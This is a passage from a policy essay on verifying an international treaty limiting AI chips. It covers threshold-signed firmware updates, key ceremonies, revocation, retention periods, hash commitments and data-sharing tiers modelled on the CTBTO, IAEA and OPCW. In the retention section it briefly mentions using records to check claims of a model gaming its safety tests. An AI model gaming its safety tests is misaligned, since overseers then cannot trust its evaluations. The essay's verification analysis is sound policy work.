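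If every state had to sign, however, any one of them could shut down everyone's chips by withholding its signature until the firmware expired. A state that had secretly found a way around the system on its own chips would have even more to gain from this. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller group, such as a majority, extend the life of the current version. But that group could publicly adopt a strict new update while secretly extending the old version for some of its own data centres. Having chips report their firmware version and putting serial numbers on every approval would make this harder.

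Someone would also need to monitor the factory, since a worker could load the wrong keys. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart and testing one finished device in every 1,000. If 1,000 devices in a large batch were compromised, this would give about a 63% chance of catching at least one.

### Three keys out of five

States could also approve updates with a threshold signature, which requires a set number of key holders to take part. Suppose the United States, China, the European Union, a group of smaller states and the inspectorate each hold one share of a signing key, and any three can sign together. Of the ten possible groups of three, four leave out China and four leave out the United States. One group, made up of the EU, the smaller states and the inspectorate, leaves out both.

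Blocking an update also takes three holders, because if only two refuse, the other three can still sign. In general, when a rule requires *k* votes out of *n*, blocking takes *n* − *k* + 1 votes, which here is 5 − 3 + 1 = 3. Aarne and Petrie write that a state needs *n* − *k* votes to block, which is one too few.

Losing a share makes it easier to block a signature. If a fire destroys the EU's share, three of the remaining four holders must sign, so any two can block. After a second loss, all three remaining holders must sign, so each has a veto. After a third, nobody can sign with that key again.

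| Rule | Holders needed to sign | Holders needed to block | Further losses before signing becomes impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 of 5, one share lost | 3 of the remaining 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 5, two shares lost | All 3 remaining | 1 | 1 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Theft has the opposite effect from loss, because a spy who copies the EU's share needs only two more holders to sign something false. The EU may not notice, since it still has its copy. The holders can deal with both loss and theft by issuing themselves new shares of the same key and destroying the old ones, as long as at least three of them can still take part. The chips would need no changes because the public key would stay the same.

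The United States and China would probably reject a plain three-of-five rule for anything important, since either could be outvoted on firmware that runs in its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason. The treaty could require three approvals, including those of the United States and China. Separate signatures would be the simplest way to do this, and would also show who had approved each update. A threshold signature usually doesn't show who approved, but it makes replacing a lost share much easier.

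The keys that unlock stored data need a different arrangement. Inspectors have to read new reports within minutes, so the inspectorate should be able to decrypt those on its own. Decrypting older records could require three of the five holders, so that a thief who broke into the inspectorate could read only the recent ones. But losing three shares would be worse here than with a signing key, because inspectors could replace a lost signing key by visiting every device, at great expense, while nobody could recover the encrypted records.

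### The internet's key ceremony

The internet already relies on a key that several people have to use together. The domain name system turns names such as un.org into network addresses, and an extension called DNSSEC adds signatures to prevent anyone from substituting a false address. The signatures all depend on a single root key. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, keeps this key in tamper-resistant devices at two sites, in Virginia and California.

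About four times a year, ICANN staff meet volunteers from the internet community at one of the sites to use the key. Each site has seven volunteers, who hold the physical keys to boxes containing smart cards. At least three of them must take part before the device can sign anything. They follow a published script while ICANN streams the event online. Another seven volunteers hold cards that protect the backup, and five of them are needed to restore it.

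An inspectorate should hold its own ceremony just as openly, so that a treaty party that distrusted the inspectorate could watch every step, compare it with the script and object on the spot.

The ceremony would offer less protection against a government. Each device contains the entire root key, so the volunteers control access to the key but don't hold pieces of it. Both sites are in the United States, whose authorities could in principle seize the devices. With a threshold signature, the five holders could keep their shares in five different jurisdictions and never bring them together, so a thief would have to break into facilities in three countries.

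Ceremonies also depend on people being able to travel. In April 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, some volunteers sent their physical keys to ICANN staff and watched remotely, and the staff prepared nine months of signatures in one session. That was a sensible compromise for an internet directory, but treaty parties would be much less willing to mail their keys to the inspectorate, so they should agree in advance on what to do if they can't meet. They would also need a procedure for urgent security patches that is faster than a quarterly meeting.

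### Replacing keys and dealing with theft

Organisations replace keys regularly so that a stolen one eventually becomes useless. But this is difficult when a chip's identity key is burned into the silicon. In a sample attestation result in Intel's documentation, the certificates for the GPU's own key don't expire until the last day of 9999. Nvidia's certificates for the firmware reference values expire in late 2027. An inspectorate using a saved copy of those values would then have to get new certificates from Nvidia or issue its own.

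Replacing a root key is hard even when nothing has gone wrong, because every system that relies on the old key has to be updated to trust the new one. ICANN delayed the first replacement of the DNSSEC root key by a year, to October 2018, after finding signs that some network operators weren't ready. A chip treaty should require every device to have a spare root key installed from the beginning, with its private half kept offline by different people from those who control the main key.

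Sometimes the signature method itself fails. Simmons's 1985 paper used two signature schemes as examples, and J. M. Pollard broke one of them in the week after Simmons presented the work. Devices that may stay in a data centre for years therefore need a secure way to switch to another method.

When someone steals a key, the inspectorate must revoke it, which means no longer accepting signatures made with it. This is manageable for a single chip. The inspectorate removes the chip from its list, and inspectors visit it or attach a separate device. If Nvidia's root key leaked, the inspectorate's own list would still limit the damage, but the inspectorate would have to treat every recent firmware update as suspect.

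The power to revoke keys can also be abused. If one government could revoke keys alone, it could suddenly make a rival's data centres appear to be breaking the treaty. A reasonable compromise would let any one of the five holders suspend a key for a few days, which would trigger an inspection, but require three holders to agree before revoking it permanently.

A thief can also use a stolen key to sign reports with old dates. Suppose somebody steals the keys for 10,000 chips on 10 June and the inspectorate finds out on 20 June. Reports from before the theft remain trustworthy if both sides already hold hash commitments to them. Reports from the ten days between the theft and its discovery are in doubt, and they cover 2.4 million chip-hours. If investigators can't establish when the theft happened, the doubt extends back to the last time inspectors found the chips intact.

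## How long should the data be kept, and where?

Inspectors can re-examine a doubtful month only if someone has kept its records, and the evidence that raises the doubt may arrive late. The CTBTO, which monitors the world for nuclear tests, regularly faces such delays. According to its *International Data Centre* page, its seismic and sound sensors can locate an explosion within hours but can't reliably show that it was nuclear. The proof comes from radioactive particles or gas, which may take days or weeks to drift to a monitoring station. Analysts then trace the particles or gas back to possible sources, which is far more useful if they still have the record of the tremor.

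An AI inspectorate's evidence could take much longer to appear. An engineer might reveal a secret training run a year after it ended, or researchers might find a new way to recognise training in old power readings. Aarne and Petrie add that a data centre's routine records could help check later claims about a specific incident, such as a model gaming its safety tests.

But each extra year of stored data would tell a thief or a hostile government more. One month's register shows where Malaysia's chips are, while five years of registers and power readings also show how fast each site grew, which sites get new hardware first and how long they take to recover from a breakdown. Some records also contain other people's secrets. Baker and colleagues point out that rerunning declared work may require stored training data or users' prompts, which could include medical records or classified intelligence.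 Even storing them might conflict with data protection rules, and some AI companies already let customers opt out of storage.

Some of these secrets also remain sensitive longer than others. The old address of a scrapped chip soon matters very little, while a medical record stays private for life. A treaty therefore needs different retention periods for different data.

### How much data there would be

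Suppose that a million enrolled chips each send a 1-kilobyte report every hour. (These are round numbers for illustration, not measurements.) They would produce

1,000,000 × 24 × 1 kilobyte = 24 gigabytes a day,

or about 8.8 terabytes a year. The CTBTO moves more than 30 gigabytes a day, counting what it receives from its stations and what it sends to governments, and its archive goes back over two decades. Twenty years of chip reports would come to about 175 terabytes. At a price that Baker and colleagues cite from 2024, $90 for a 2-terabyte drive, the drives would cost about $8,000. Guards, backups and staff would cost far more, but an inspectorate could easily store these reports centrally.

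Network traffic is much bulkier. A 400-gigabit-per-second link that is always busy moves 4,320 terabytes a day, so even a 1% sample comes to about 43 terabytes, as much as the million chips would report in nearly five years. A data centre with 1,000 such links would collect 43 petabytes of samples a day. Storing one day's samples would take $1.9 million worth of drives, and sending them abroad would need a connection of 4,000 gigabits a second, so they would have to stay on site.

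The text that users exchange with a model takes up much less space. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing it would add roughly 0.01% or less to the cost of running the model. Secrecy is the main reason to keep this text on site.

### Originals on site, fingerprints with the inspectorate

Under the IAEA's model agreement for nuclear inspections, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), a state can ask inspectors to study sensitive design information on its own premises. The information never has to leave, as long as inspectors can readily examine it again. If AI data were kept on site in the same way, hash commitments would let inspectors confirm that the record they open in 2030 is the one the operator stored in 2027.

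*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device between a data centre and the outside world that would fingerprint everything going in or out. The operator would keep the originals for as long as the agreement required. Inspectors could check them much as in the low-trust draft, except that the originals would be in a cabinet sealed by both the host state and the inspectorate. For a random check or a dispute, both sides would open the cabinet, load the records the inspectorate had named into the computers in the on-site checking room, and then reseal the cabinet.

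Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus fairly cheap parts. Their device should make it much harder to get the results of a secret training run out of the building without leaving a record, though it would not stop the run itself.

The cabinet has to hold other records besides traffic. If the operator encrypts its internal connections, it must also keep the keys, because losing one small key file could make terabytes of saved traffic useless. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors need saved checkpoints and the job's settings to rerun part of a training job. Baker and colleagues would also have the operator record the seeds of any random numbers.

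The inspectorate can keep very little data. Suppose the device divides a day's traffic into a million pieces and hashes each one to produce a 32-byte fingerprint. It then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, hashes those results in pairs, and continues until one fingerprint remains, forming a structure called a Merkle tree. The inspectorate needs to store only the final fingerprint. To prove later that a piece belongs to that day, the operator supplies the piece and one neighbouring fingerprint from each level of the tree. There are 20 levels, because 2²⁰ is just over a million, so these fingerprints take up 640 bytes. The device should produce a final fingerprint every few minutes, because if it produced only one a day, anyone who had broken into the device could alter that day's records until midnight.

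Short records need extra protection. A chip's power reading in whole watts might have only 700 possible values, so a thief could hash all 700 and see which one matches the stored hash. To prevent this, the device can add a long random number to each record before hashing it, and the operator keeps that number with the original record. Both sides should help generate the number, because a side that chose it alone could use it to hide a message. Cankaya and colleagues use a joint coin-flip procedure to generate random values in their device.

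### When the originals are missing

A fingerprint can't replace a destroyed or withheld record. The operator could burn the sealed cabinet, or the host state could keep inspectors away from it, as Iran did with the IAEA's camera recordings. A fingerprint also can't show that the original reading was true.

Regular random checks at least show whether the operator still has the originals. They are good at catching careless storage, but they can easily miss a short gap, such as when a state has erased the records of one incriminating night. One missing hour is only about 0.011% of a year, so even 3,200 checks, the number in an example by Cankaya and colleagues, would find it only about 31% of the time.

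Nuclear inspectors don't have to prove what happened in such a gap. Under the IAEA model, the agency's board can act if it finds that the agency cannot verify that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. The board must consider how much assurance the inspections have provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest that a treaty could presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, or make the refusal itself a violation. They propose responding to ambiguous evidence with requests for clarification, then a focused investigation and more intrusive checks. In extreme cases, the chips would have to be off during the investigation.

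The response should depend on how much forbidden work the gap could have hidden. At the speed assumed earlier, a data centre with 10,000 H100s would need about 28 hours to reach the MIRI draft's upper limit on training runs. If it loses ten minutes of records, an explanation may be enough, but if it loses a weekend, inspectors should visit. The treaty should also require gaps to be added together, because ten minutes a day would amount to 28 hours in 168 days. If an accidental fire destroys records, the operator isn't guilty, but the missing chip-hours should still count as unverified, because otherwise an operator hiding forbidden work would have a reason to start a fire.

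### How long other monitoring bodies keep records

The one-year minimum for keeping ships' positions is about the same as Nvidia's default for Fleet Intelligence. The IMO standards also call for regular backups at another site. Under these standards, data centres should supply positions from the last four days within 30 minutes, those up to 30 days old within an hour, and anything older within five days. An inspectorate could similarly move old chip reports to slower, better-protected storage.

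The IMO's *Resolution MSC.263(84)* (2008), which the current standards replaced, set the same minimum for the exchange's journal of message headers. The IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) lists another draft revision, so the rules may soon change again.

US rules on reporting to the IAEA set a longer period. Anyone who has to file a report must keep the supporting papers for three years from the due date or the filing date, whichever is later, according to the copy of the rules on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes US regulations.

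| Records | Period | Who keeps them |
|---|---|---|
| Ship positions (IMO, current standards) | At least one year, and until the IMO accepts the audit | The ship's data centre, with off-site backups |
| Message headers (IMO, 2008 standards) | At least one year, and until the IMO accepts the audit | The international exchange |
| Papers behind US reports for the IAEA (CustomsMobile) | Three years from the due date or filing date, whichever is later | Whoever had to file the report |
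| Sensitive nuclear design information (IAEA) | No number of years in this clause, but inspectors must be able to examine it again | The state, on its own premises |
| Nuclear-test monitoring data (CTBTO) | Over two decades so far, as a practice and not a stated rule | The CTBTO, in Vienna |

IMSO sees only 30 days of the archived data, so a long archive doesn't guarantee a thorough audit. An AI treaty should require operators to keep the full record and let the auditor choose which month to examine.

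### Default periods for an AI treaty

None of these rules fits AI chips exactly, so any retention periods for them are a matter of judgement. The following would be a reasonable starting point for negotiators.

| Data | Where | Suggested period |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and identity keys | Inspectorate | Until five years after the chip's certified destruction |
| Location, attestation and power reports | Inspectorate | Three years in full, then monthly summaries |
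| Hash commitments | Inspectorate and host state | As long as the treaty lasts |
| Checkpoints and settings from declared training runs | On site, under seal | Three years after the run |
| Users' prompts and the model's replies | On site, under seal | 90 days, with a small random sample for three years |
| Traffic between chips | On site, under seal | One week, with a small random sample for three years |

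Baker and colleagues would keep sensitive data for a shorter time, perhaps only days, especially when checks find no discrepancies. This would protect users' privacy better, but few whistleblowers come forward within days. Cost also matters for traffic between chips. At the drive price above, storing a week of samples from 1,000 links would take about $14 million in drives, and storing 90 days would take $175 million.

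Keeping only a small sample for the long term is a compromise, because the sample has a good chance of catching a violation that went on for weeks but could easily miss one that lasted an hour. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could choose the sample from the hashes, without seeing the data. They warn that an operator who learned the choice while work was still running could change its behaviour in response. The inspectorate should therefore choose only after it has received all of the day's hashes.

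### Stopping deletion during a dispute

Disputes can easily outlast these periods. Under the IAEA model, each side has 30 days to name an arbitrator, and the two arbitrators then have another 30 days to choose a chairman. Two months could pass before anyone looked at the evidence, and by then the operator could have lawfully deleted any traffic records it had to keep for only a week.

A treaty therefore needs a dispute hold, which is an order to stop deleting specified records. The inspectorate should be able to impose one immediately, and the operator should have to comply even while its government contests the order. Similarly, under the IAEA model, the board can require a state to act in urgent cases before the dispute procedure finishes.

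If the inspectorate placed a hold on the data from one night in March, the operator would learn what it suspected. The inspectorate could hide its interest by holding the whole quarter's data, or by regularly placing holds on randomly chosen dates. But a rival could use repeated holds to build a permanent archive of another country's secrets. Each hold should therefore expire after, say, 90 days unless an independent panel renews it.

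### Proving deletion and protecting backups

Nobody can prove that every copy of a file is gone. Inspectors can watch a machine shred the drives from the sealed cabinet, but a spy may already have copied them. Encryption helps with the copies inspectors can't find. If the inspectorate encrypts each month's reports under a separate key, destroying that key makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including the backups. Under the three-of-five arrangement for older records, this means publicly destroying at least three of the five shares, so the remaining holders can't rebuild the key. Destroying the key would not help if the spy had already copied it or the decrypted reports.

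Both sides should sign a list of the fingerprints whose original records they have destroyed. Otherwise an inspector in 2032 might mistake a lawful deletion for a missing record. The operator should also destroy the random numbers it stored with short records, so that a thief could learn nothing useful from the old fingerprints.

The inspectorate should keep backups of its central archive in a second country, in case a fire destroys the first archive or a hostile host government blocks access to it. On-site originals are harder to protect. A second sealed copy elsewhere in the same country would protect against fire, but the government could seize both. It couldn't seize an encrypted copy held abroad, but a thief could steal that copy and keep it until the encryption could be broken. Most states would probably accept only the domestic copy, at least for model checkpoints and raw traffic.

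### When a party leaves

The IAEA's model agreement stays in force for as long as the state belongs to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but that clause sets no rule for data the agency already has. An AI treaty should set rules for keeping and using a departing state's data before any state wants to leave. If a departing state could demand the deletion of its records, a violator could destroy the evidence by withdrawing. But states would be more reluctant to join if the inspectorate could keep and use everything forever, since a future rival might benefit from their old registers.

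A fair rule would freeze the central records on the day a state withdraws from the treaty. The inspectorate could read them only to investigate what the state did while it was a party, and would delete them after five years unless a dispute was unresolved. The treaty should also require several months' notice of withdrawal, during which inspectors could check the disputed originals in the sealed cabinets. A state rushing to finish a dangerous model might ignore the notice period, leaving the other parties with only the central reports and the fingerprints.

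A state that leaves the agreement may also keep other countries' data. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would each hold a copy of every register, so if either left, it would still know where Malaysia's chips were. The inspectorate could order the departing government to delete its copy but could not check that it had done so.

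## Should every treaty party see the same data?

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would see everything the technical body received, and other states would see only what those two chose to share. The nuclear test-ban treaty, the IAEA's inspections and the Chemical Weapons Convention each have different rules for who sees the data, and a chip treaty could borrow from all of them.

### The same records for every government

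The *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (CTBTO, 2022), which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1996, gives all parties an "equal right of verification", whatever their technical and financial means. The treaty's secretariat must store all its monitoring data, raw and processed, and let every party read them. Parties can also ask for the secretariat's methods so that their own experts can repeat the analysis.

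The treaty isn't in force yet. It needs ratification by 44 named states, and only 35 of them had ratified by August 2025, according to CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025). But most of the monitoring stations already work, and the 187 states that have signed the treaty already have a right to all the data. The commission preparing for the treaty took a separate decision on access for this interim period, CTBTO's *Annex 9, Decision on access to IMS data and IDC products* (1998). (IMS is the network of stations, and IDC is the data centre in Vienna.)

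Suppose the ground shakes somewhere in Central Asia and a seismic station in a neighbouring country records it. The record then travels like this:

1. The station, which its host country owns and operates, sends signed and time-stamped data to Vienna, either directly or through the host's national data centre. The 50 primary seismic stations send data continuously, and 120 auxiliary stations send them on request.
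2. Computers in Vienna work out which signals from different stations belong to the same event. They issue automatic lists one, four and six hours after it.
3. Analysts correct the lists and publish a reviewed bulletin within two days.
4. The centre also screens out events that look like earthquakes or other non-nuclear causes, and gives numbers for how well each event meets the screening criteria.
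5. Each government receives the data and bulletins it wants through a secure account. Its national data centre, often an earthquake institute, can then do its own analysis.

The treaty also leaves the final judgement about what an event was to the states, and the centre doesn't prejudge it in its bulletins. An official in Vienna therefore never has to accuse a nuclear power of cheating. But governments with the same records can still disagree, as they have about a 2020 event in China.

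This openness has limits. A government must protect information it receives in confidence and use it only for treaty purposes. It may shield sensitive sites unrelated to nuclear tests. The secretariat must protect what its inspectors learn about civil and military activities.

Researchers outside government get much less. Under the terms in CTBTO's *vDec*, access is free, but the researcher's organisation must sign a confidentiality contract. At most three people may request data, and they must state their nationality. They receive only the data their study needs and may not pass them on. They may publish their results but not the raw data. CTBTO's *Procedures for Access to IMS Data and IDC Products by Contractors*, which covers organisations doing research for the secretariat, also withholds the screened bulletins. The secretariat sees each publication in advance and has five working days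 to object.

A chip inspectorate could use similar contracts to let universities test its methods on old records with the site names removed. Outside researchers might find mistakes that both the inspectorate and governments would be reluctant to announce.

### Conclusions from the IAEA

The IAEA's inspectors work inside nuclear plants, and the agency shares much less than the CTBTO does. It keeps what it learns about a facility confidential, and other states mainly see its conclusions. Under the IAEA's model agreement, its inspections are only for verifying that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons or other nuclear explosives.

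Other governments learn more about a state when there are problems with its compliance, as they did about the undeclared uranium and uncounted centrifuges in Iran. A state with a clean record can keep far more private.

This suits a company that makes nuclear fuel and doesn't want its competitors to read its inspection file. But a government that distrusts the agency can't redo the agency's calculations. If an AI inspectorate worked this way, a powerful state could quietly influence its director to change a conclusion, and no other government would have the records needed to detect the change.

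### Declarations for all, trade secrets for a few

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) takes a middle course. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* requires the OPCW's secretariat to routinely give every party the data it needs to be assured that the others are complying. This data includes each state's initial and annual declarations and general reports on the results of verification.

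The secretariat guards everything else closely. Its staff may see confidential information only if they need it for their work, and may not pass it to any state. They sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it. As far as possible, the secretariat stores records in a form that doesn't directly identify the plant, and some photographs and plans can stay locked up at the plant. A state also gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee receives clearance to see confidential information about activities on its territory.

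The OPCW's revised confidentiality policy (2017) has three levels of secrecy. "Restricted" information would do some harm if it leaked, "protected" information could do substantial harm, and "highly protected" information would do serious harm. An inspection report might be protected, while a list of a company's customers and how much each one buys might be highly protected. The state that supplies the information chooses the level.

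A state could try to abuse this by labelling everything highly protected. The policy prevents that by letting the label determine only how carefully recipients must guard a document. The secretariat can still send them any document the convention entitles them to, and a state may not use a label to conceal a violation. A chip treaty also needs to keep labels from determining who receives data, because otherwise a host state could avoid monitoring by classifying its data.

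If a state alleges a leak, the OPCW's director-general has to investigate. When there is enough evidence for a case against an employee, the director-general can suspend them or withdraw their access during the investigation. If the investigation takes more than three months, those involved should get a progress report. A guilty employee faces disciplinary measures and, in a serious case, may lose immunity from prosecution. If a government seems to be responsible, it must explain how it handled the information, and the matter can go to the OPCW's executive council.

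A Confidentiality Commission handles disputes between a state and the organisation over leaks. Its 20 members, four from each of five world regions, serve in a personal capacity. The commission tries mediation first. If that fails, it reports on the facts and recommends what to do next.

A chip treaty would probably need something stronger than recommendations. The OPCW is also not liable under the convention for leaks by its own staff. If such a leak gave a company's secret formula to a competitor, the culprit might be prosecuted, but the company could not hold the organisation responsible for its losses.

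### Why chip records are more sensitive than tremors

An underground explosion shakes the ground in other countries whether or not the government that set it off wants them to know. A distant seismometer can record the shaking without revealing anything about the products or customers of nearby factories. Sharing the record therefore does the host very little harm and can bring benefits such as tsunami warnings.

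Chip records come from inside the data centre and can expose military and commercial secrets, so they are much more like records from a chemical plant than measurements of an earthquake. The location of each chip could reveal that an army had installed 2,000 of them at a base, and the power readings would show when they were unusually busy. A company's competitors could see when it started and finished a large training run, and guess when its next model would come out.

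Sharing chip data also improves the evidence less than sharing seismic data does. Stations in several countries can record the same tremor, so if a government falsified one station's data, it would conflict with data from the others. Records of a chip's activity come only from the chip and the devices around it. If 100 governments receive those records, they may find errors in the analysis, but they won't add any new measurements.

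### Equal rights without equal use

The CTBTO distributes about 14 terabytes of data and bulletins a year. Governments need trained staff to make sense of them, and many don't have enough. Similarly, most coastal states don't request all the ship positions they could.

The treaty obliges the Vienna centre to help states build this ability, and the CTBTO provides free software and training. In 2022, 26 years after the treaty opened for signature, it started a dedicated programme, the *National Data Centres-for-All Initiative*. The programme helps governments set up secure accounts and national data centres, and installs equipment in the least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island states.

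Two of its 2024 training courses, one on seismic and sound data and the other on radioactive particles, each had participants from 12 countries. Brazil and Malaysia sent people to both, so the courses reached 22 countries, about 12% of the signatories. A country that takes a course may also still lack a working data centre afterwards.

The number of signatories without a working national data centre is hard to establish. The CTBTO says its network connects more than 100 centres, but that figure includes tsunami warning centres as well as national data centres, and governments can also use their accounts without a dedicated link.

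The United States, by contrast, has given the CTBTO software it developed for its own national data centre, and the CTBTO is building its new analysis system on it. Experts from 25 national centres are testing part of that system. This is generous and useful, but it means that some governments help to write the tools while others are still learning to use them.

The gap would probably be wider for chips, because the people who know how to interpret records from a large AI data centre work mostly for a few companies and governments. If every party received every chip's records, the United States and China would learn far more about Malaysia than Malaysia would learn about them. An equal right to raw data would therefore mostly help the states that already have the best intelligence services. But a small state that received only the inspectorate's conclusions would have to take them on trust.

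### Four levels of chip data

A treaty could reduce both problems by giving all parties a summary simple enough for any finance ministry to check, while keeping the detailed records with the inspectorate and the host state. No existing treaty does exactly this, so the numbers and deadlines below are suggestions.

| Level | What it contains | Who can read it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-chip records | Identity keys, ping times, attestations and power readings | The inspectorate's analysts, and the host state for chips on its territory | Within minutes |
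| Site totals | A code for each site, its approximate size and its exact number of unverified chip-hours, with national totals | All parties | Monthly |
| Alerts | The site's code, the rule that triggered the alert and the chip-hours affected | The host state, then all parties | Within 6 hours for the host and 24 hours for the others |
| Conclusions | What inspectors found, why, and what they could not verify | All parties, with a public version | After each investigation, and once a year |

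Suppose a site with the code K-17 has 10,000 H100s, and 200,000 of its 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month are unverified. At the speed assumed earlier, a training run needs about 280,000 chip-hours to reach the MIRI draft's upper limit, so a run over the limit could not have fitted into that month's unverified hours.

If the next month also has 200,000 unverified chip-hours, the total is 400,000, and the operator could have fitted in a run over the limit by pausing and resuming it. Any government can do this calculation by hand. The inspectorate should publish the number of chip-hours as well as the percentage, because a small percentage can be a lot of computing at a large site. The unverified share in this example is 2.8% a month, which at a site with 100,000 chips would be 2 million chip-hours, about seven times what the run needs.

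The table gives only an approximate size for each site because the exact size would reveal more than the calculation requires. Publishing a site's total chip-hours would also reveal its exact size, since anyone could divide 7.2 million chip-hours by the 720 hours in the month and get 10,000 chips. A range, such as 5,000 to 20,000 chips, hides the exact number. The unverified chip-hours can still be exact, and parties can check that the figures for all the sites add up to the national total.

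Monthly totals would arrive too late to stop a run that takes 28 hours, so the treaty also needs alerts. Public rules should trigger them automatically. One rule might trigger an alert when a site builds up 28,000 unverified chip-hours within a week, a tenth of what the forbidden run needs. Another might do so when responses from two places use the same identity key.

Many alerts would be false. If the inspectorate checks 300 sites every day and 0.1% of the checks raise a false alarm, it will issue about 110 false alerts a year (300 × 365 × 0.001). Governments might start to ignore them, or use them as propaganda against a rival. Each alert should therefore state only the facts, and the inspectorate should tell all parties when it has an explanation. The test-ban treaty sets a useful deadline by giving a state 48 hours to answer a request for clarification. If the request came through the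 executive council, all the other parties learn of both the question and the answer.

The host state would hear about an alert first, which gives it some time to hide evidence. It could not delete the per-chip records, since the inspectorate would already have them, but it could order the operator to erase the network traffic stored on site. An alert should therefore automatically start a dispute hold on the stored traffic. If the inspectorate is acting on a whistleblower's tip, it should not issue an alert until its inspectors are ready to enter the site.

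The test-ban treaty's division of labour would mostly work for drawing conclusions. The inspectorate would report that it could not account for 400,000 chip-hours at K-17 and that these would have been enough for a run over the limit, and the parties would decide whether this was a breach. But they may take months to agree, so emergency measures such as sending in inspectors or switching off the chips should not depend on that decision.

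### A small state suspects a large one

Suppose K-17 is in the United States, and Malaysia suspects that someone is training a forbidden model there. Under the test-ban rule, Malaysia would receive all the site's records but might not have anyone who could interpret them, and every rival of the United States would receive them too. Under the IAEA's approach, Malaysia would mostly have to wait for the inspectorate's conclusion.

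With site totals, Malaysian officials could add up the two months themselves and see that a forbidden run was possible. They might not want to say so in public, since Malaysia depends on the United States for chips. The test-ban treaty lets a party ask the director-general for relevant information, and the director-general tells the executive council about the request only if that party wants. A chip treaty should likewise let a government ask privately before it has to ask formally.

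Malaysia might also suspect that the inspectorate had made a mistake in its calculations, or had changed the results under American pressure. Under the test-ban treaty, a state can have its own software installed at the Vienna centre to analyse the data there. A chip inspectorate could offer this too. Malaysia, perhaps with help from a university, would write a program that recalculated the unverified chip-hours from the per-chip records. The inspectorate would run the program on its own computers and release only the result.

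A hostile state could use such programs to spy. Even if each program returned only a yes or no, 20 well-chosen questions could single out one chip among a million, since each answer can halve the number of candidates. The inspectorate should therefore accept only calculations of agreed kinds and limit how many each party can request. The host state should be able to read the program and raise objections with an independent panel, but not veto the program. All parties should also receive the result, which would make the service much less attractive to a spy. The Vienna centre already shares with everyone the expert analyses it does for individual states.

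If Malaysia and the United States still disagreed, a panel modelled on the OPCW's commission could look at the per-chip records under an oath of secrecy. It should exclude citizens of both countries and, unlike that commission, have the power to order an inspection. Malaysia would still be relying on other people's judgement, but neither Washington nor the inspectorate's director would have chosen those people.

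All of this works only for enrolled chips, so Malaysia would learn nothing about a data centre that the United States had never declared.

### A large state fears becoming a target

Suppose China has 3,000 enrolled chips at a military laboratory and fears that the United States would attack the laboratory in a crisis. Under the test-ban rule or the MIRI draft, the United States would receive the laboratory's location data. Under the four-level scheme, it would see a code, an approximate size and the number of unverified chip-hours each month.

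The code would protect small sites better than large ones, which intelligence agencies can probably find anyway. It would also fail if China had only one site of a given size. The inspectorate could widen the size ranges until each contained at least five sites.

Alerts could also reveal a location. If the inspectorate announced that K-17 had stopped reporting at 14:05 on Tuesday, and newspapers reported a power cut in one Chinese city at the same minute, the code would do little to hide where K-17 is. Alerts to other states should therefore give the day and the chip-hours but not the exact time.

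The inspectorate would still need the address to inspect the site. It could follow the OPCW's practice of separating records from the names of the places they describe. Most analysts would see only a code for each site, and a few people who plan inspections would hold the list that matches codes to addresses. Ping times alone roughly locate a chip, so the staff who check them should not also see the power readings. China should also get 30 days' notice before anyone receives access to its records, so that it has time to object to, say, a former American intelligence officer.

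The United States and China might reject the scheme for the opposite reason, that it gives them too little of each other's data to analyse for themselves. They could still exchange their own per-chip records under a separate agreement, much as Washington and Moscow exchanged missile telemetry, but they could not exchange another country's records, such as Malaysia's. The chemical weapons rules similarly allow any information to be released if the state it concerns agrees.

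China might still refuse to let its military laboratory appear in the site totals, even under a code. The treaty should not exempt the laboratory from monitoring, because a forbidden training run could move there. As a compromise, the treaty could let each state combine a few sensitive sites into one entry, with no more than 5% of its chips, while the inspectorate still receives each site's records. For a country with a million chips, that entry could cover 50,000, which could reach the training limit in under six hours if they worked as a single cluster. The combined sites would therefore need the same alerts as all the others.

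## Does an inspectorate with its own chip data still need national intelligence?

An inspectorate with no data of its own could investigate only what governments chose to tell it. If the United States shared its suspicions about China but not about an ally, the inspectors would spend their time in China. Reports from every enrolled chip would let them find their own cases. At K-17, the example site with 400,000 unverified chip-hours over two months, they could justify a visit by adding up those hours, without a tip from anyone.

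The reports would also help the inspectorate check the tips it does receive. An intelligence agency may share a conclusion but withhold the evidence because it could expose a spy or a tapped phone. If an agency told the inspectorate that K-17 had run a secret job on the night of 4 March, the inspectorate could check that night's power readings without knowing how the agency had found out. It could also catch some false tips, such as one a government invented to get inspectors into a rival's laboratory. An accused state would find it harder to dismiss the inspectors as tools of its enemies if the same published rules triggered alerts in every country.

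### The alleged Chinese test of June 2020

The CTBTO, the nuclear test-ban organisation, recently had to check an accusation like this in public. At the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 6 February 2026, DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of carrying out a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 (DiNanno, 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). He said China had hidden its tests by decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory of the test-ban treaty.

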